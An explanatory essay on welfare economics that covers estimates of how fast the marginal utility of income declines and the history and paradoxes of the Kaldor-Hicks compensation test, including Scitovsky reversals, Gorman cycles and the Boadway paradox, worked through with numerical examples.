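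The table lists the main estimates. Clara earns ten times as much as Ben, and the last column shows her willingness to pay for the same gain in utility as a multiple of his.

| Evidence | Main assumption | η | Clara's WTP as a multiple of Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction and happiness surveys | Equal steps on the scale are equal gains for everyone | 1.24 | 17 |
| Gifts of $10,000 | The same | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 to 3 |
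| British insurance | People avoid risk only because marginal utility falls | 2.19 | 155 |
| British saving | People smooth their spending only because marginal utility falls | 1.58 | 38 |
| British income tax | Taxes cost everyone the same utility | 1.52 | 33 |

### Averages of the estimates

Groom and Maddison pooled their own British estimates with Layard and colleagues' estimate from British data and got 1.53, with a confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. The interval is this narrow largely because the recent tax estimate receives about 85 per cent of the weight. The pooling formula gives more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors, and the tax estimate has by far the smallest. Its standard error measures only how closely British taxes fit the equal-sacrifice formula, and does not allow for the possibility that British governments never aimed at equal sacrifice. Without this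 estimate, the average is 1.60 and the interval is more than twice as wide.

Groom and Maddison also report that the differences between the methods are small enough to be due to chance. But the test's p-value is 0.076, not far above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the insurance and wellbeing estimates differ by almost three standard errors when only those two are compared.

In 2023 Acland and Greenberg, whose utility weights depend on η, averaged a wider set of 1,711 estimates from 158 British and American studies. Their mean is 1.61, with an interval from 1.18 to 2.05. Most of the studies concern saving, and their individual results vary widely: 14 per cent of the saving estimates are negative, which would mean that an extra dollar is worth more to the rich, and 26 per cent are above 5. Studies since 2000 average only 1.1. Acland and Greenberg are reassured that the differences between methods,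 countries and periods are not statistically significant when considered together. But so few of the studies rely on anything other than saving that this test could easily miss a real difference.

HM Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom to review the evidence, and in June 2026 they recommended a value of 1.25 instead of the current 1.0. (Ben Groom also co-authored the British estimates.) They put most weight on taxes, reported wellbeing and expert opinion. They used evidence on risk and saving only as a check, because people's caution in their private choices need not match what a government should assume about the public. They also found that estimates vary with context. Those from domestic taxes are commonly between 1 and 2, while those from decisions about foreign aid can be below 1.

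In an earlier survey of over 200 economists, the average answer was 1.35 and the median was 1. In Freeman and Groom's own survey, the median was 1 overall and 1.4 among a subgroup of experts. One respondent complained that the number was "more supposition than rooted in sound evidence" but wanted to leave it at 1. The experts presumably know the same studies, so their answers are not independent evidence.

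Freeman and Groom suggest also checking what each value of η implies for a transfer of money. Suppose the government takes a pound from someone who has twice as much to spend as the recipient, and part of it is lost on the way. At η = 1, the transfer does more good than harm if the loss is less than 50 per cent. The limit is 58 per cent at 1.25, 65 per cent at 1.5 and 75 per cent at 2. Someone who finds a 75 per cent loss unacceptable has a reason to reject η = 2, although that reason may be moral and have little to do with how much people benefit from money.

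### Do choices reveal marginal utility at all?

Hammitt's point that choices show only a ranking also applies to the estimates from risk and saving, which he considers logically flawed. The person who would accept a certain $70,700 instead of the uncertain salary behaves as if her utility were the logarithm of her income. But suppose that her wellbeing is simply proportional to her income, so that η is 0, and that she also dislikes risk for its own sake. She might then rank each gamble by the certain income that she would accept in its place:

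value of a gamble = exp(average of ln y)

When income y is certain, this value is just y. The exponential function is strictly increasing, so applying it doesn't change how the person ranks the gambles, and they make the same choices as before.

The same argument applies to saving. If someone spreads her spending evenly over the years, each extra dollar in a year may add less to her wellbeing than the one before, or she may just like a steady life. As with gambles, a function that increases with the total utility of her plan fits the same behaviour but has a different marginal utility.

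Economists have often assumed that choices involving risk or time avoid the problem that ordinal utility only ranks options. Layard and colleagues, for example, say such choices could in principle reveal how fast marginal utility falls (η), though they distrust the results in practice. Acland and Greenberg think choosing η is a technical matter that requires no moral judgment. Hammitt thinks judgment is needed even before analysts face the better-known objection, from the economist Lionel Robbins, to comparing different people's utility.

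His argument is logically correct, but it does not make all evidence worthless. Reported wellbeing is not a choice, so if it is poor evidence, that is for a different reason. People can also judge differences directly. Most of us have a view on whether an extra $10,000 would improve a life more at an income of $20,000 or $100,000, and if such judgments are consistent enough, they define a cardinal scale. However, no purchase or gamble could confirm them, because nobody can choose between two changes that start from different incomes.

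### The Bernoulli axiom

The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler make it possible to use evidence from choices under risk by adding an assumption, the Bernoulli axiom, that people are risk-neutral in wellbeing. If wellbeing runs from 0 to 100, a person should be indifferent between a certain 50 and a coin toss between 10 and 90. She may still dislike gambling with money, but only because money has diminishing value for her. The axiom rules out the exponential function and any other function that would change the relative sizes of her gains, so η can be inferred from her choices between gambles.

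Hammitt explains that Broome and Adler use the axiom differently. Broome defines the measure of wellbeing so that the axiom holds. His version therefore cannot be false, but the quantity he defines may not be what we care about when we ask who gains more from a dollar. Adler uses the axiom to conclude that judgments about differences in wellbeing and choices between gambles give the same scale, which is a substantial claim. Someone who would rather have a decent life for certain than an even chance of a wonderful or a miserable one seems to be cautious about wellbeing itself, but the axiom implies that she must have misjudged how good or bad those lives would be.

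The axiom also makes attitudes to risk relevant where there is no risk. If two people have the same income but one is more cautious, they will generally benefit by different amounts from a guaranteed $100, which Hammitt finds perverse. Anyone who accepts the axiom should also give the evidence on risk more weight than the other evidence, although it is the least consistent, with estimates of 2.19 from insurance, 3 to 5 from hypothetical choices and 7.3 from financial markets. If the highest estimate were right, Clara would pay an implausible 20 million or so times as much as Ben for an equal gain.

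### When people's utility functions differ

So far we have assumed that everyone has the same utility function. If Dan has η = 1 and Eva has η = 2, we also need a way to put their utilities on one scale. One common method is to choose two reference incomes and assume that both people are equally well off at each. Another, which Hammitt attributes to Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, is to choose a single income, such as the poverty line, and assume that both people are equally well off there and gain equally from an extra dollar.

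Suppose Dan and Eva both earn $20,000. On a scale with reference points of $10,000 and $100,000, Eva is better off than Dan, and an extra dollar does her about 28 per cent more good than it does him. On a scale based on a poverty line of $10,000, she is worse off than Dan, and an extra dollar does her only half as much good as it does him. Switching from the first scale to the second would therefore lead a utilitarian with one dollar to give away to choose Dan instead of Eva, even though only the scale has changed.

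Even if we knew η for every person, we therefore still could not tell whose gain is larger. Most applied work avoids this difficulty by giving everyone the same utility function. Hammitt considers it impractical to measure how well each individual turns money into wellbeing, and suggests using only observable characteristics, such as income, age and health. He expects an extra dollar to be worth less to older people with the same income, because they have fewer years left to spend it and are less likely to be supporting children. Illness also lowers the value of an extra dollar, unless the person has to pay for her own treatment.

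### Which decisions depend on η

It is still reasonable to believe that an extra dollar usually matters less to a richer person. If η were 0, an extra $1,000 would improve Clara's life as much as Ben's. The surveys and the cash experiment are both evidence against this, unless the whole pattern comes from how people fill in questionnaires.

How quickly the value of an extra dollar falls is a more open question. A range from 1 to 2 includes the estimates from wellbeing surveys, saving and taxes, as well as the averages. The cash experiment suggests a lower value. So do the American studies of what people pay to avoid a risk of death, assuming a given reduction in risk is worth the same to everyone. A careful analysis would therefore also try a value of about 0.5.

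Many decisions come out the same across the whole range. When two people would pay different amounts for two small benefits, the poorer person gains more utility if η is above:

ln(ratio of their WTP) / ln(ratio of their incomes)

For the two footbridges, where Clara would pay $200 and Ben $100, the threshold is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.3, so Ben's bridge does more good at any value from 0.5 to 2. If Clara would pay $2,000, the threshold rises to 1.3, so her bridge does more good at the 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend but not at the 1.53 that Groom and Maddison found. If she would pay more than $10,000, her bridge does more good at every value up to 2.

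If η is between 1 and 2, the comparison is uncertain when the ratio of WTP lies between the ratio of incomes and its square. If one person earns 10 per cent more than another, it is uncertain only when she would pay between 10 and 21 per cent more. If she earns a hundred times as much, it is uncertain whenever she would pay between 100 and 10,000 times as much.

The evidence is also weakest for the largest income gaps. Acland, writing for Equitable Growth (2025), says that researchers know little about marginal utility outside a range of about $14,000 to $140,000 in household income, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85 per cent of American households fall within that range. Outside it, results from the isoelastic formula are mostly extrapolation. At η = 1.6, the formula implies that a dollar is worth about 1,600 times as much at an income of $5,000 as at $500,000.

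## What does the Kaldor-Hicks test ask, and why was it adopted?

Early in the twentieth century, economists argued for redistribution on the grounds that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Arthur Pigou, the leading welfare economist of the time, reasoned in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that a transfer from a rich man to a poor man of similar temperament satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, and so raises total satisfaction. He conceded that incomes exaggerate the difference between the two men, because economic welfare depends on consumption, and someone with twenty times another person's income may consume only five times as much.

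### Robbins's objection

In 1932 Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, denied that science could support this conclusion. He did not dispute that a person values each extra pound less as he grows richer. But saying that a pound means less to a rich man than to a poor man requires comparing two people's satisfaction, and Robbins argued that no observation could settle such a comparison. If the rich man insisted that he got ten times as much pleasure from a good dinner as the poor man did, nothing either of them bought could prove him wrong. Robbins thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction might be a good moral principle, but that an economist who relied on it was no longer speaking as a scientist.

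Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, writes in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that Pigou and his followers had presented the case for a progressive income tax as a finding of economics, and that after Robbins it looked like an ethical judgment. Almost every policy, not only taxation, makes someone worse off, so an economist who cannot weigh one person's loss against another's gain can recommend almost nothing. Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, warned in 1938 that the economist as an adviser would be "completely stultified".

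Some economists rejected Robbins's premise. Pigou replied in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that the whole subject would vanish if nobody could call one amount of welfare greater or less than another. More recently, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng has defended comparing welfare between people as common sense and revived an old proposal to use the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. But many younger economists of the 1930s accepted Robbins's objection and looked for a way to give advice without comparing people's satisfactions.

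### The repeal of the Corn Laws

Harrod had illustrated the difficulty with Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846. These laws restricted grain imports, so repeal made bread cheaper and reduced landlords' incomes. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod thought that saying the community gained more than the landlords lost required treating everyone as equal in some sense.

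Nicholas Kaldor, another economist at the London School of Economics, answered him in a short 1939 paper. If repeal leaves the country's total money income unchanged, any income the landlords lose goes to other people. The government could tax away that extra income and give it to the landlords, so that everyone had the same money income as before. But bread is now cheaper, so the same income buys more. Everyone, including the landlords, could therefore be better off, and we can know this without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

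Kaldor added that the economist only has to show that such compensation is possible. Whether the landlords should actually receive it, he wrote, was "a political question" (quoted by Feldman in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*). His example made this easy to accept, because the landlords were generally richer than the people who bought bread, so a utilitarian would probably have approved of repeal even without compensation. But Kaldor's argument doesn't depend on the losers' incomes, so it applies equally when they are poor.

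John Hicks built a general theory on Kaldor's argument later that year in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). He compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could substitute his own thermometer, which Hicks thought was the way of the prophet and the social reformer. He could average the readings, but he would have to weight them, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights, even equal weights, to another. Or he could follow Kaldor and look for changes that would let every reading rise once the gainers had compensated the losers.

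Hicks also noticed that Pigou and his predecessor Alfred Marshall ignored differences in the marginal utility of money between rich and poor when they added up benefits, although their own principles required them to count these differences. Under the new approach, economists still added up the same unweighted amounts of money, but they gave the total a different meaning. Hicks explained that consumer surplus is the compensation buyers would need if they lost the chance to buy a product, so calculating it does not require comparing different people's satisfaction. A surplus of $100 now meant that $100 would be left over after everyone had received compensation, rather than that society had gained a certain amount of satisfaction.

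### Two versions of the test

Kaldor's version is the usual one, in which the gainers would compensate the losers after the change. If the change is too small to affect market prices, it passes when:

gainers' total WTP for the change > losers' total WTA for their losses

The other version starts from the situation before the change. The change passes if the losers could not pay the gainers enough to give it up:

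gainers' total WTA to go without the change > losers' total WTP to prevent it

Hicks's 1939 paper proposes the same criterion as Kaldor's, as Feldman notes, although textbooks often call the second version Hicks's. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky proposed requiring a change to pass both versions, because a change and its later reversal can both pass Kaldor's version.

The two versions nearly always agree when the stakes are small, but they may disagree when the stakes are large. Suppose that Ben, who earns $20,000 a year and has logarithmic utility, would need $20,000 to make up for losing his home. He would pay at most $10,000 to prevent the loss, since halving his income would hurt him as much as losing the home. If Clara, who earns $200,000, would pay $15,000 for the change that takes his home, the change fails Kaldor's version, because $15,000 would not fully compensate him. But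 it passes the second version, because she would want about $16,200 to give it up, which is more than he would pay. The second version therefore counts a poor person's loss only up to the amount he can pay to prevent it.

### One project, with and without payment

In the next example the two versions agree. A town could close Clara's street to through traffic and send the cars past Ben's house. Clara would pay $300 for the quieter street, and Ben would need $200 to put up with the noise. If the closure costs nothing and affects nobody else, it passes the test by $100.

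With logarithmic utility, $300 is worth about 0.0015 to Clara, as much as a 0.15 per cent rise in income. Ben's loss is about 0.01, the equivalent of 1 per cent of his income. The outcome for each of them depends on how much Clara pays him:

| Payment from Clara to Ben | Change in Clara's utility | Change in Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.00150 | −0.00995 | −0.00845 |
| $200 | +0.00050 | 0 | +0.00050 |
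| $250 | +0.00025 | +0.00247 | +0.00272 |
| $300 | 0 | +0.00494 | +0.00494 |

Without a payment, Ben loses more than six times as much utility as Clara gains. His loss is larger than her gain whenever η is above about 0.18, and all the main estimates are higher than that. A utilitarian would approve of the closure only if Clara paid him at least $189, which is close to full compensation, but the Kaldor-Hicks test gives the same answer in every row.

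The table also leaves out the cost of moving money from Clara to Ben. If collecting and delivering the payment cost the town more than $100, no arrangement could leave them both better off. Hicks insisted that economists should count such costs, including any production lost because of the taxes that pay for compensation. He expected this to rule out many reforms with small gains. An analyst who subtracts $200 from $300 ignores these costs, and so applies an easier test than Hicks intended.

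### The size of the total and its division

The test was attractive mainly because it seemed to separate the size of the total from how people divide it. Kaldor said it justified Pigou's practice of splitting welfare economics into production and distribution. Economists could then speak as experts about production and leave distribution to politicians. Duke University's *Welfare Economics* (2023), a set of lecture slides, quotes Hicks's claim that this was "a perfectly objective test". A socialist and a conservative could both accept that the gains from repeal were large enough to compensate the landlords, even if they disagreed about whether to compensate them.

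The same division of labour later appealed to lawyers. In *Law and Economics from the Perspective of CLS*, Duncan Kennedy, a critic of the approach, describes the mainstream view that judges should choose private law rules by the Kaldor-Hicks test and leave distribution to taxes and transfers passed by the legislature. Economists use the test similarly to defend free trade. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of foreign cars. Car buyers gain far more in dollars than workers and shareholders in the domestic industry lose, so free trade passes the test even if nobody compensates the losers.

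The separation is useful for describing a policy. A town council would want to know that Clara's $300 gain is more than Ben's $200 loss. But economists run into difficulty when they treat passing the test as a reason to go ahead. If the council closes the street and pays Ben nothing, it has to believe that Clara's gain justifies his loss, which is the kind of comparison the test was supposed to avoid. The Duke slides report the complaint that the test brings comparisons between people in "through the back door".

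Hicks knew that governments often failed to compensate the losers. Economic progress, he wrote, had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". Even so, he did not think that the losers should always receive compensation. They might not deserve much consideration, or they might have been expected to foresee the risk. He advised considering every reform together with some plan for compensation, and approving it only after considering the effects of both.

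Cayford (2023) argues in *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise* that Kaldor and Hicks considered actual payment essential, and that later economists abandoned this condition. This overstates Kaldor and Hicks's position, since both wrote that economists cannot settle whether the losers should be paid. But Cayford is right that payment matters. Until Ben receives some money, Clara's willingness to pay more than he would accept does not show that the two are better off overall, because a dollar may be worth much more to him.

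Scitovsky also argued that an economist who supports a reform only when the losers are compensated shows a preference for the existing distribution of income. Cayford answers that the existing distribution is only a baseline for measuring change, as the present sea level is for measuring its rise. That is a good reply if the aim is to find out whether a reform has made everyone better off. But requiring compensation as a condition for reform does protect existing incomes. Full compensation for the landlords, for example, would have left them as rich as the Corn Laws had made them.

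### Sen's dilemma

The economist Amartya Sen posed this difficulty as a dilemma. If the gainers compensate the losers, the test is redundant, because we can already see that nobody is worse off. If they do not, the test does not justify the losses, because a payment that nobody makes does not help the losers. In the street example, the closure with a payment of $250 is a Pareto improvement. Without the payment, Ben has more noise and no money, and it is hard to see why he should be reassured that Clara could have paid him.

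Despite this dilemma, the test has a more modest use: a town council, for example, could use it to decide which projects deserve a compensation plan, provided that it then carried out the plan. If a project fails the test, no payment between the people affected could make it acceptable to all of them. If it passes, it may be worth looking for a practical way to pay the losers.

Economists still disagree over whether this is enough. *CBA Generalized* describes two camps. The first accepts only Pareto improvements, unless it uses a social welfare function that states its value judgments openly. The second accepts the arguments of Kaldor and Hicks, and with them cost-benefit analysis. To answer Sen, the second camp needs a reason why an uncompensated loss can be acceptable to the person who bears it, and Hicks had suggested one in 1941.

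### Gains over many projects

Hicks argued that a community should judge changes together. If it carried out every change that passed the test, people who lost from one would probably gain from others, and after enough time almost everyone would be better off. Ben may lose from the street closure this year, but next year he may gain from a new bus route or cheaper electricity. Gains like these would compensate him without any payment from the people who gained from the closure.

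This could work only if there are many projects and none does so much damage that later gains cannot make up for it. A steelworker who loses his job at 58 has little time to benefit from the next thirty years of reforms. The losses also have to fall on different people each time, unlike those in Nyborg's example of the power line and the waste site.

The last condition is especially hard to meet when projects pass or fail by WTP. Suppose the town considers 100 projects that affect only Clara and Ben. Clara would gain and Ben would lose from 50 of them, and the other 50 would do the reverse. Each person's stake in a project is random, with every amount from zero to 1 per cent of that person's income equally likely. With logarithmic utility, their stakes are therefore equal on average in utility, but in dollars Clara's go up to $2,000 and Ben's only up to $200.

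About 95 per cent of the projects that favour Clara will pass, compared with 5 per cent of those that favour Ben. Over all the projects, Clara can expect to gain about 0.25 in utility, as much as she would gain from a 28 per cent rise in income. Ben can expect to lose about 0.22, equivalent to losing almost a fifth of his income, and more projects would increase his expected loss.

If Clara and Ben had the same income, Hicks's argument would succeed. Half the projects on each side would pass, and each person could expect to gain about 0.08, as much as from a 9 per cent rise in income. The result would be the same with unequal incomes if the town compared gains and losses in utility instead of dollars. The argument therefore relies on people having similar incomes, or on a correction for the differences.

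It is also more convincing for the changes in production that Hicks mainly wrote about than for changes in noise, safety or travel time. If a new machine lowers one person's earnings by $200 and raises another's by $300, these amounts do not depend on how rich either person is. As long as such gains and losses fall on rich and poor alike, Ben can expect to gain as many dollars as Clara over many changes. But with quiet or safety, Clara's higher WTP would repeatedly outweigh his.

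### Wealth as a value

In the 1970s the American legal scholar Richard Posner went further than Kaldor or Hicks, arguing that courts should maximize total wealth. By wealth he meant the value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for it or accept to give it up. Hammond (1982), reviewing Posner's book in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, observes that Posner seems to regard maximizing wealth as equivalent to the Kaldor-Hicks test. But Posner presented it as an ethical principle, which he thought was better founded than utilitarianism, whereas Kaldor had offered only the economist's part of an argument.

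One of his reasons was precision, since we can add up dollars more easily than happiness. Another was that a utilitarian has to count the pleasure a sadist takes in hurting others, which could outweigh his victims' suffering if it were great enough. In a system that maximises wealth, the sadist has to pay his victims whatever they demand, and he can spend no more than he has. Hammond objects that this protects only people who are able to exercise their rights, and does little for young children with callous parents, or for animals.

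In *Is Wealth a Value?*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) denies that wealth is a value at all. He imagines that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment. Society now has $1 more wealth, because the book belongs to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin asks whether society is better off in any respect. The transfer also creates $1 of wealth in a variation where Derek is poor and ill, and would sell the book, one of his few comforts, for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich in this version, and wants the book on the off chance that he will read it one day.

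Dworkin thinks the extra dollar from the tyrant's transfer has no value, even as something to set against the unfairness to Derek. He therefore disagrees both with people who think wealth matters above everything else and with the many who would count the dollar as a good effect of an unfair transfer. If more wealth leads to more happiness or opportunity, it is good for that reason, and we should check whether it does so in the case at hand.

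Posner's reply, *The Value of Wealth* (1980), accepts some of this by defending wealth as a means to other ends. He argues that a society that pursues wealth will end up with an attractive combination of happiness, rights and help for the less fortunate. Courts that enforce contracts and protect property encourage people to work and trade, and in a market Amartya has to pay for the book. This is plausible as a general claim about legal systems, but it does not help in cases like the street closure, where the dollar total rises by $100 and the people affected are worse off overall.

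His other reply was that the losers have consented. Someone who loses a lottery cannot complain, because he accepted the risk when he bought the ticket. Similarly, a rule of accident law that reduces everybody's insurance costs compensates drivers in advance, including those who later have an accident and recover no damages. This resembles Hicks's argument about many projects and has the same weakness. Clara would agree in advance to choose projects by WTP, but Ben, who knows that he earns $20,000, would not.

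Ben might agree if he did not know whether he would have his own income or Clara's, because he could then expect to gain about 0.016 over the 100 projects from choosing by dollars. But he could expect to gain about 0.083 if the town compared utilities, so he would choose that rule instead. In any case, Posner rejected agreements made in ignorance of one's own position, because they allow "the claims of the nonproductive".

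He wrote that, on this view, people who cannot earn enough to support themselves "are entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone with wealth cares about them. He admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities", but saw no way to avoid it that was consistent with any major ethical system. Hammond replies that utilitarianism avoids it easily, since a utilitarian counts people's wellbeing whether or not they have anything to pay with.

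## Can the compensation test contradict itself?

Scitovsky found that a change can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test and that, once the change is made, reversing it can pass too. This inconsistency is a problem even for economists who are untroubled by uncompensated losses.

### Scitovsky's reversal

Suppose Ann and Ben consume only two goods, a and b, and each has the utility function √a + √b. Both would rather have one unit of each good (utility 2) than two units of one and none of the other (utility 1.41). The table shows two states of their economy, X and Y, before and after a transfer between them.

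| | Ann's a and b | Ann's utility | Ben's a and b | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State X | 2, 0 | 1.41 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| State Y | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 2 | 1.41 |
| Y, if Ben gives Ann one b | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| X, if Ann gives Ben one a | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

A move from X to Y benefits Ben and harms Ann. In Y, Ben could give Ann one unit of b, which would leave him as well off as in X and her better off. If he gave her 0.9 units, both would be better off than in X, so the move passes the test. A move back to X benefits Ann and harms Ben. But in X, Ann could give Ben one unit of a, which would leave her as well off as in Y and him better off, so this move passes too. By this test, each state is better than the other. Feldman notes that Scitovsky called this an "absurd result".

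The contradiction arises because the test compares the actual distribution of goods in the old state with any possible distribution of the goods in the new one. This gives an advantage to whichever state is new.

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman used an example of this kind in 1980 to argue that the test is useless for making decisions. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reply that such cases hardly ever matter in practice. They point out that both of Coleman's states are wasteful. In X, for example, Ann could swap one unit of a for half a unit of b, which would raise both people's utility to 1.71, so it is odd to debate a move to Y instead. They add that a reversal may disappear if compensation is costly, though in this example more than 83 per cent of the payment would have to be lost before it reached the recipient.

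Their main result is that, with fixed production possibilities, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. This can't hold for Ann and Ben, who would buy more of both goods if they had more to spend. The proof measures all compensation in a single good, whereas Ben gives compensation in b and Ann gives it in a.

Reversals can also occur without waste. Suppose one farm policy produces only wheat, all of which goes to Ann, who prefers olives. Another produces only olives, all of which go to Ben, who prefers wheat. Neither harvest could be shared differently without harming its owner. But after a switch from wheat to olives, Ben could give Ann nearly all the olives, leaving her better off than she was with the wheat. After a switch back, Ann could do the same for Ben with the wheat.

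Just and colleagues accept that reversals are possible when each policy allows more of one good and less of another. They think governments can usually avoid the problem by adjusting a project's size or design, and that new technology normally expands what an economy can produce. Their argument is convincing for crops, since the farm could grow olives for Ann, but less convincing for a hydroelectric dam, because nobody can build it without flooding the valley.

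### The double test and its cycles

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes Kaldor's test and the reverse change fails it. By definition, two states can then no longer each rank above the other. But more pairs of states go unranked, as Choi acknowledges in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, and X and Y are one such pair.

The double test can still be inconsistent when there are three or more options. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that it is not transitive: if one state beats a second and the second beats a third, the first need not beat the third. It may even lose to it. To see how, add a third person, Fay, and a third crop, and change the owners' tastes:

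| Crop | Who gets the harvest | Her or his ranking of the three harvests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Ann | Olives, wheat, grapes |
| Olives | Ben | Grapes, olives, wheat |
| Grapes | Fay | Wheat, grapes, olives |

A switch from wheat to olives passes the double test. Ben could give Ann nearly all the olives, which she prefers to the wheat she lost. If they switched back, Ann could not compensate Ben even with all the wheat, because he likes it less than olives. For the same reasons, switches from olives to grapes and from grapes to wheat also pass. A government that followed the test would keep switching from wheat to olives to grapes and back to wheat, and each switch would count as an improvement under the test.

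The three rankings form the same pattern as the voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gorman discussed how his result relates to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

### Samuelson's frontiers

Paul Samuelson pointed out that Scitovsky's double test still depends too much on how goods are distributed. The test can give different results for two distributions of the same goods, even though a transfer could turn either into the other. In *Evaluation of Real National Income*, Samuelson (1950) therefore compared all the distributions that each state makes possible.

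Samuelson used the utility possibility frontier, a curve that shows the highest utility Ben could have for each level of Ann's, given the goods available. By his standard, one state is better than another only if its whole frontier lies further out. Then, for any distribution of the old goods, some distribution of the new goods would be better for everyone.

In the first example, an efficient distribution gives Ann and Ben the two goods in the same proportion. Both X and Y then have the frontier:

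(Ann's utility)² + (Ben's utility)² = (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83

The two states offer identical possibilities, so neither is better. The actual distributions add up to only 3 on the left-hand side, far inside the frontier, so a transfer in either state could do a lot of good.

Samuelson's standard can't produce reversals or cycles, because if one frontier lies outside a second and the second outside a third, the first lies outside the third. But it ranks few real policies, because frontiers cross whenever one policy offers more to people with one set of tastes and another offers more to people with different tastes, as with the wheat and olives. HET Website's *The Paretian System* adds that applying the standard requires knowing how people would value goods under every possible distribution.

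Samuelson originally asked whether growth in real national income shows that a society is better off and, as Feldman explains, concluded that it doesn't. The goods people buy this year may be worth more at this year's prices than last year's goods would be, but we can't infer from this whether the frontier has moved outwards.

### The Boadway paradox

Analysts usually add up compensating variations, which are positive for gainers and negative for losers, rather than check whether the gainers could compensate the losers. In 1974 the economist Robin Boadway showed that the total can be positive even when compensation is impossible.

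Suppose there are always 16 units of a and 16 of b. Ann spends three quarters of her money on a and Ben spends three quarters of his on b, whatever the prices (their utility functions are a^¾ b^¼ and a^¼ b^¾). The good that the richer person spends more on is therefore the more expensive one.

| | Prices of a and b | Ann's a and b | Ann's income | Ben's a and b | Ben's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
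| Ben is rich | $1, $2 | 6, 1 | $8 | 10, 15 | $40 |
| Ann is rich | $2, $1 | 15, 10 | $40 | 1, 6 | $8 |

Suppose a reform moves them from the first row to the second. At the new prices, Ann would need $11.31 to be as well off as before. She has $40, so her compensating variation is $28.69. Ben would need $28.28 and has $8, so his is −$20.28. The total is $8.40, so the reform passes the test. But the economy has the same goods as before, and the old distribution was already efficient, so no payment from Ann could leave both of them better off than they were. If the government reversed the reform, the total would again be $8.40.

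The sums go wrong because each person's calculation assumes that prices will stay the same when the compensation changes hands. Ben could regain his old utility with $28.28 only by buying lots of b while it costs $1. If Ann and Ben had just enough money to reach their old utilities at these prices, they would want 24 units of b between them, and there are 16. In general, for a reform that only redistributes existing goods:

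total compensating variation = value of all the goods − cheapest cost of everyone's old utility

Both terms use the new prices. The second can't be larger than the first, because people could always reach their old utility by buying their old goods. The second is smaller whenever the new prices let someone reach their old utility for less money by buying different goods. Feldman therefore describes the inconsistency as the norm in such cases, and considers the sum a worse test than Kaldor's. The sum contradicts itself whenever Kaldor's test does, and can also contradict itself when Kaldor's test does not.

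*The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (Johansson and Kriström, 2022) shows that the paradox disappears if analysts use the prices that would prevail after the compensation had been paid. The gains and losses from a pure redistribution then sum to zero. This solution is sound, but the analyst has to predict how hypothetical payments would change every relevant price. It also can't remove Scitovsky's reversals, in which compensation really is possible in both directions.

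### When the sum is reliable

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) argue in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations* that, when lump-sum transfers are possible, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for a potential Pareto improvement. An analyst can therefore use the sum to reject projects but not to approve them.

For a positive total to be sufficient as well, people must have almost identical, quasi-homothetic preferences. This means that each person's spending on each good rises in a straight line with income, and the lines have the same slope for everyone. If Clara and Ben each received another $100, they would have to divide it the same way between food, rent, travel and everything else, even though her income is ten times his. Redistribution would then leave total demand, and so prices, unchanged. Blackorby and Donaldson conclude that real economies don't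 meet this condition.

The sum is also reliable if relative prices don't change, which Feldman identifies as the standard assumption of cost-benefit studies, so the paradox is unimportant for a footbridge. In the example, the relative price of good a rises fourfold, and the false gain is 17.5 per cent of total income. If the relative price had risen by 10 per cent, the false gain would have been less than 0.1 per cent. The danger is greater with a carbon tax or a trade agreement, since such policies are largely meant to change relative prices.

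### Who holds the right at the start

The gap between WTP and WTA causes a different problem, even when prices are constant, because the test can leave a right with whoever already has it. In the earlier case, Clara wants a change that would force Ben out of his home. If Ben has a right to stay, Clara can't buy him out, because she would pay at most $15,000 and he would want at least $20,000. If Clara has a right to go ahead, Ben can't pay her to stop, because he would pay at most $10,000 and she would want at least $16,200.

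Neither move passes here, which is the opposite of a reversal. The two moves can't both pass when everyone's WTA is above their WTP and all payments are in money, although Choi attributes Scitovsky's paradox to the difference between WTA and WTP. That difference usually creates a bias towards the existing allocation of rights.

The economists Glick and Lozada compare the two values to the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, which are equally valid but have different meanings. They also call WTP "willingness and ability to pay" to remind readers that income limits it.

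In 1991 Michael Hanemann showed that the size of the gap depends both on how much richer a right makes its owner and on how easily other goods can replace the one at stake. If a shop sells a perfect substitute for $10, nobody needs more than $10 in compensation or would pay more than $10 to avoid the loss. If nothing can replace the good, the gap can be unlimited. The gap also depends on η. If η were 2 instead of 1, and Ben would still pay half his income to keep his home, no amount of money would make up for losing it.

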